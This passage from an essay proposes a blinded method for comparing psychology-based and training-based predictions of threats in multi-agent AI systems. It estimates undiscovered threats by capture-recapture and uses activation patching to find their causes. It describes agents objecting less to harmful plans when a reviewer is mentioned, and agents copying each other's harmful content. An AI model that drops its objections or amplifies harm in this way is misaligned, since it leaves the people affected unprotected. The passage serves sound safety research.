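Unreported failures make the problem worse. If 20 research groups each test a different finding about people, and only the six whose findings hold for agents publish, readers see six successes and no failures, although the real success rate is 30%. Both Krishnan's account of his simulation and the Workerville paper by Luo and colleagues are more useful than most because they report failures as well as successes.

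Explanations based on training are just as flexible. Subagent training could explain why an agent gives way to other agents, and competitive training could explain why it refuses to. A fair comparison must therefore require both sides to commit to predictions in advance.

### Predictions before tests

The comparison could work in four steps:

1. Two teams receive the same description of a new agent system and the same amount of time, say two weeks. One team works from research on people in organisations, and the other from training incentives and system architecture.
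2. Each team writes up to 40 predictions before anyone runs a test. Every prediction takes the form of a complete threat model and says how large the effect must be to count.
3. An editor removes wording that gives away the source. "Diffusion of responsibility will reduce objections" becomes "agents will object less often if their prompt mentions a reviewer". The editor also merges duplicates and keeps a record of who predicted what.
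4. A third team tests the predictions in random order without knowing where they came from.

The limit of 40 matters because a team that could submit hundreds of guesses would get some right by luck. The editor could also mix in decoys, which are plausible predictions that neither approach supports. If the third team confirmed one in three decoys, its tests would be too easy to pass.

A group of ordinary software engineers could spend the same two weeks listing whatever worries them, without using either approach. Confirmed threats that also appear on their list would not count as novel for either team. The third team could then test the countermeasures and rate each threat's severity, so that ten trivial findings would not outweigh one dangerous one.

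The hardest choice is whether the team working from training incentives should have access to the developer's training records, which most outsiders cannot see. In the international nuclear study, analysts could not visit the simulator or interview operators, and some felt this prevented an adequate analysis. Running the comparison with and without the training records would give separate answers for developers and outsiders.

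### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose, in an invented example, that the tests confirm 18 threats from the psychology team and 24 from the training and architecture team, and that 12 of these are the same. Together the teams found

18 + 24 − 12 = 30

different threats. The overlap can also give an estimate of how many threats neither team found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

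Here, the psychology team found 12 of the other team's 24 threats, or half. If it also found half of all the threats there were to find, then its 18 threats are half the total, so the total is 36. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 18 × 24 ÷ 12 = 36

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found, m is the number they share, and N is the estimated total. Six threats would then remain undiscovered. The psychology team would have found 50% of the total, the other team 67%, and the two together 83%.

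The calculation assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent, meaning that each team is as likely to find a threat the other team found as one the other team missed. This is doubtful, because some threats are obvious to everyone. Suppose there were really 48 threats, and both teams found the eight obvious ones. Of the remaining 40, the psychology team found ten and the other team found 16, with four in common. The teams' totals would still be 18 and 24, with 12 in common, and the formula would still give 36. But the teams would have missed 18 threats instead of six.

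If the teams tend to notice different kinds of threat, their findings will overlap less than those of independent searches, and the estimate will instead be too high. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero. Both errors could occur in this comparison, because the teams will have read about the same incidents but will look for different causes. Treating 36 as a rough guide would be safer than treating it as a count of the remaining threats.

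Even if the teams worked independently, chance would leave a wide margin. A standard formula gives a range of about 30 to 43 threats.

The result also depends on what counts as one threat. The published figures for the collision-avoidance system give an estimate of 22 × 21 ÷ 13, or about 35.5 hazards. But two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. If each of those pairs counts as one hazard, FMEA found 19 and the methods shared 11. The estimate becomes 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38, and the estimated number of hazards that both methods missed rises from about 5.5 to 8.

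The invented result would not show that training and architecture is the better source. Of the 18 threats that only one team found, the training and architecture team found 12 and the psychology team found six. If both teams were equally likely to find each of these threats, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

The psychology team's six extra threats also would not show that a company should pay for both approaches, because a second team working from training and architecture might have found six more too. If pairs with one team from each approach usually found more threats than pairs using the same approach, psychology would be contributing something that extra effort alone would not. This comparison is another reason to have several teams per approach.

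### Whether similar behaviour has a similar cause

The third team's tests can confirm that agents behave as predicted, but can't always show why. Further behavioural tests can rule out some explanations. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, can check explanations more directly.

*Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) argues that existing work mostly documents failures in groups of agents without explaining why they happen. It distinguishes groupthink from toxic agreement, in which agents copy and amplify each other's harmful content. Both could produce the same log of a unanimous bad decision, but they might need different remedies.

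One technique they recommend is activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another and sees whether the behaviour changes. Suppose an agent objects to a harmful plan in 90% of runs when it works alone, but in 50% when its prompt mentions a reviewer. The researcher could copy one piece of internal activity at a time from the first kind of run into the second. If copying a particular piece brought objections back up to about 90%, that piece would probably be part of the cause of the drop.

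The researcher could then look for the same activity in other situations. If it also changed when the prompt mentioned an automatic spell-checker, the agent would probably not be leaving the decision to a colleague. If it changed in the same way when the model read stories about people who expect somebody else to act, that would support the imitation argument. The study of GPT-4o described earlier found a similar link between misbehaviour and morally questionable characters.

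Lee and colleagues propose recording such results on "mechanism cards", which would list the parts of the model involved, the evidence, testable predictions and possible places to intervene. A card could show that two failures share a cause even if psychologists describe them with different theories, or that one theory covers two unrelated failures. However, the paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. They also acknowledge that analysing large groups this way would take a lot of computing.

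Researchers also need access to a model's internal activity. Companies rarely give outsiders this access, so independent teams would mostly have to use open models. A comparison with people would remain incomplete because psychologists still disagree about the human mechanism.
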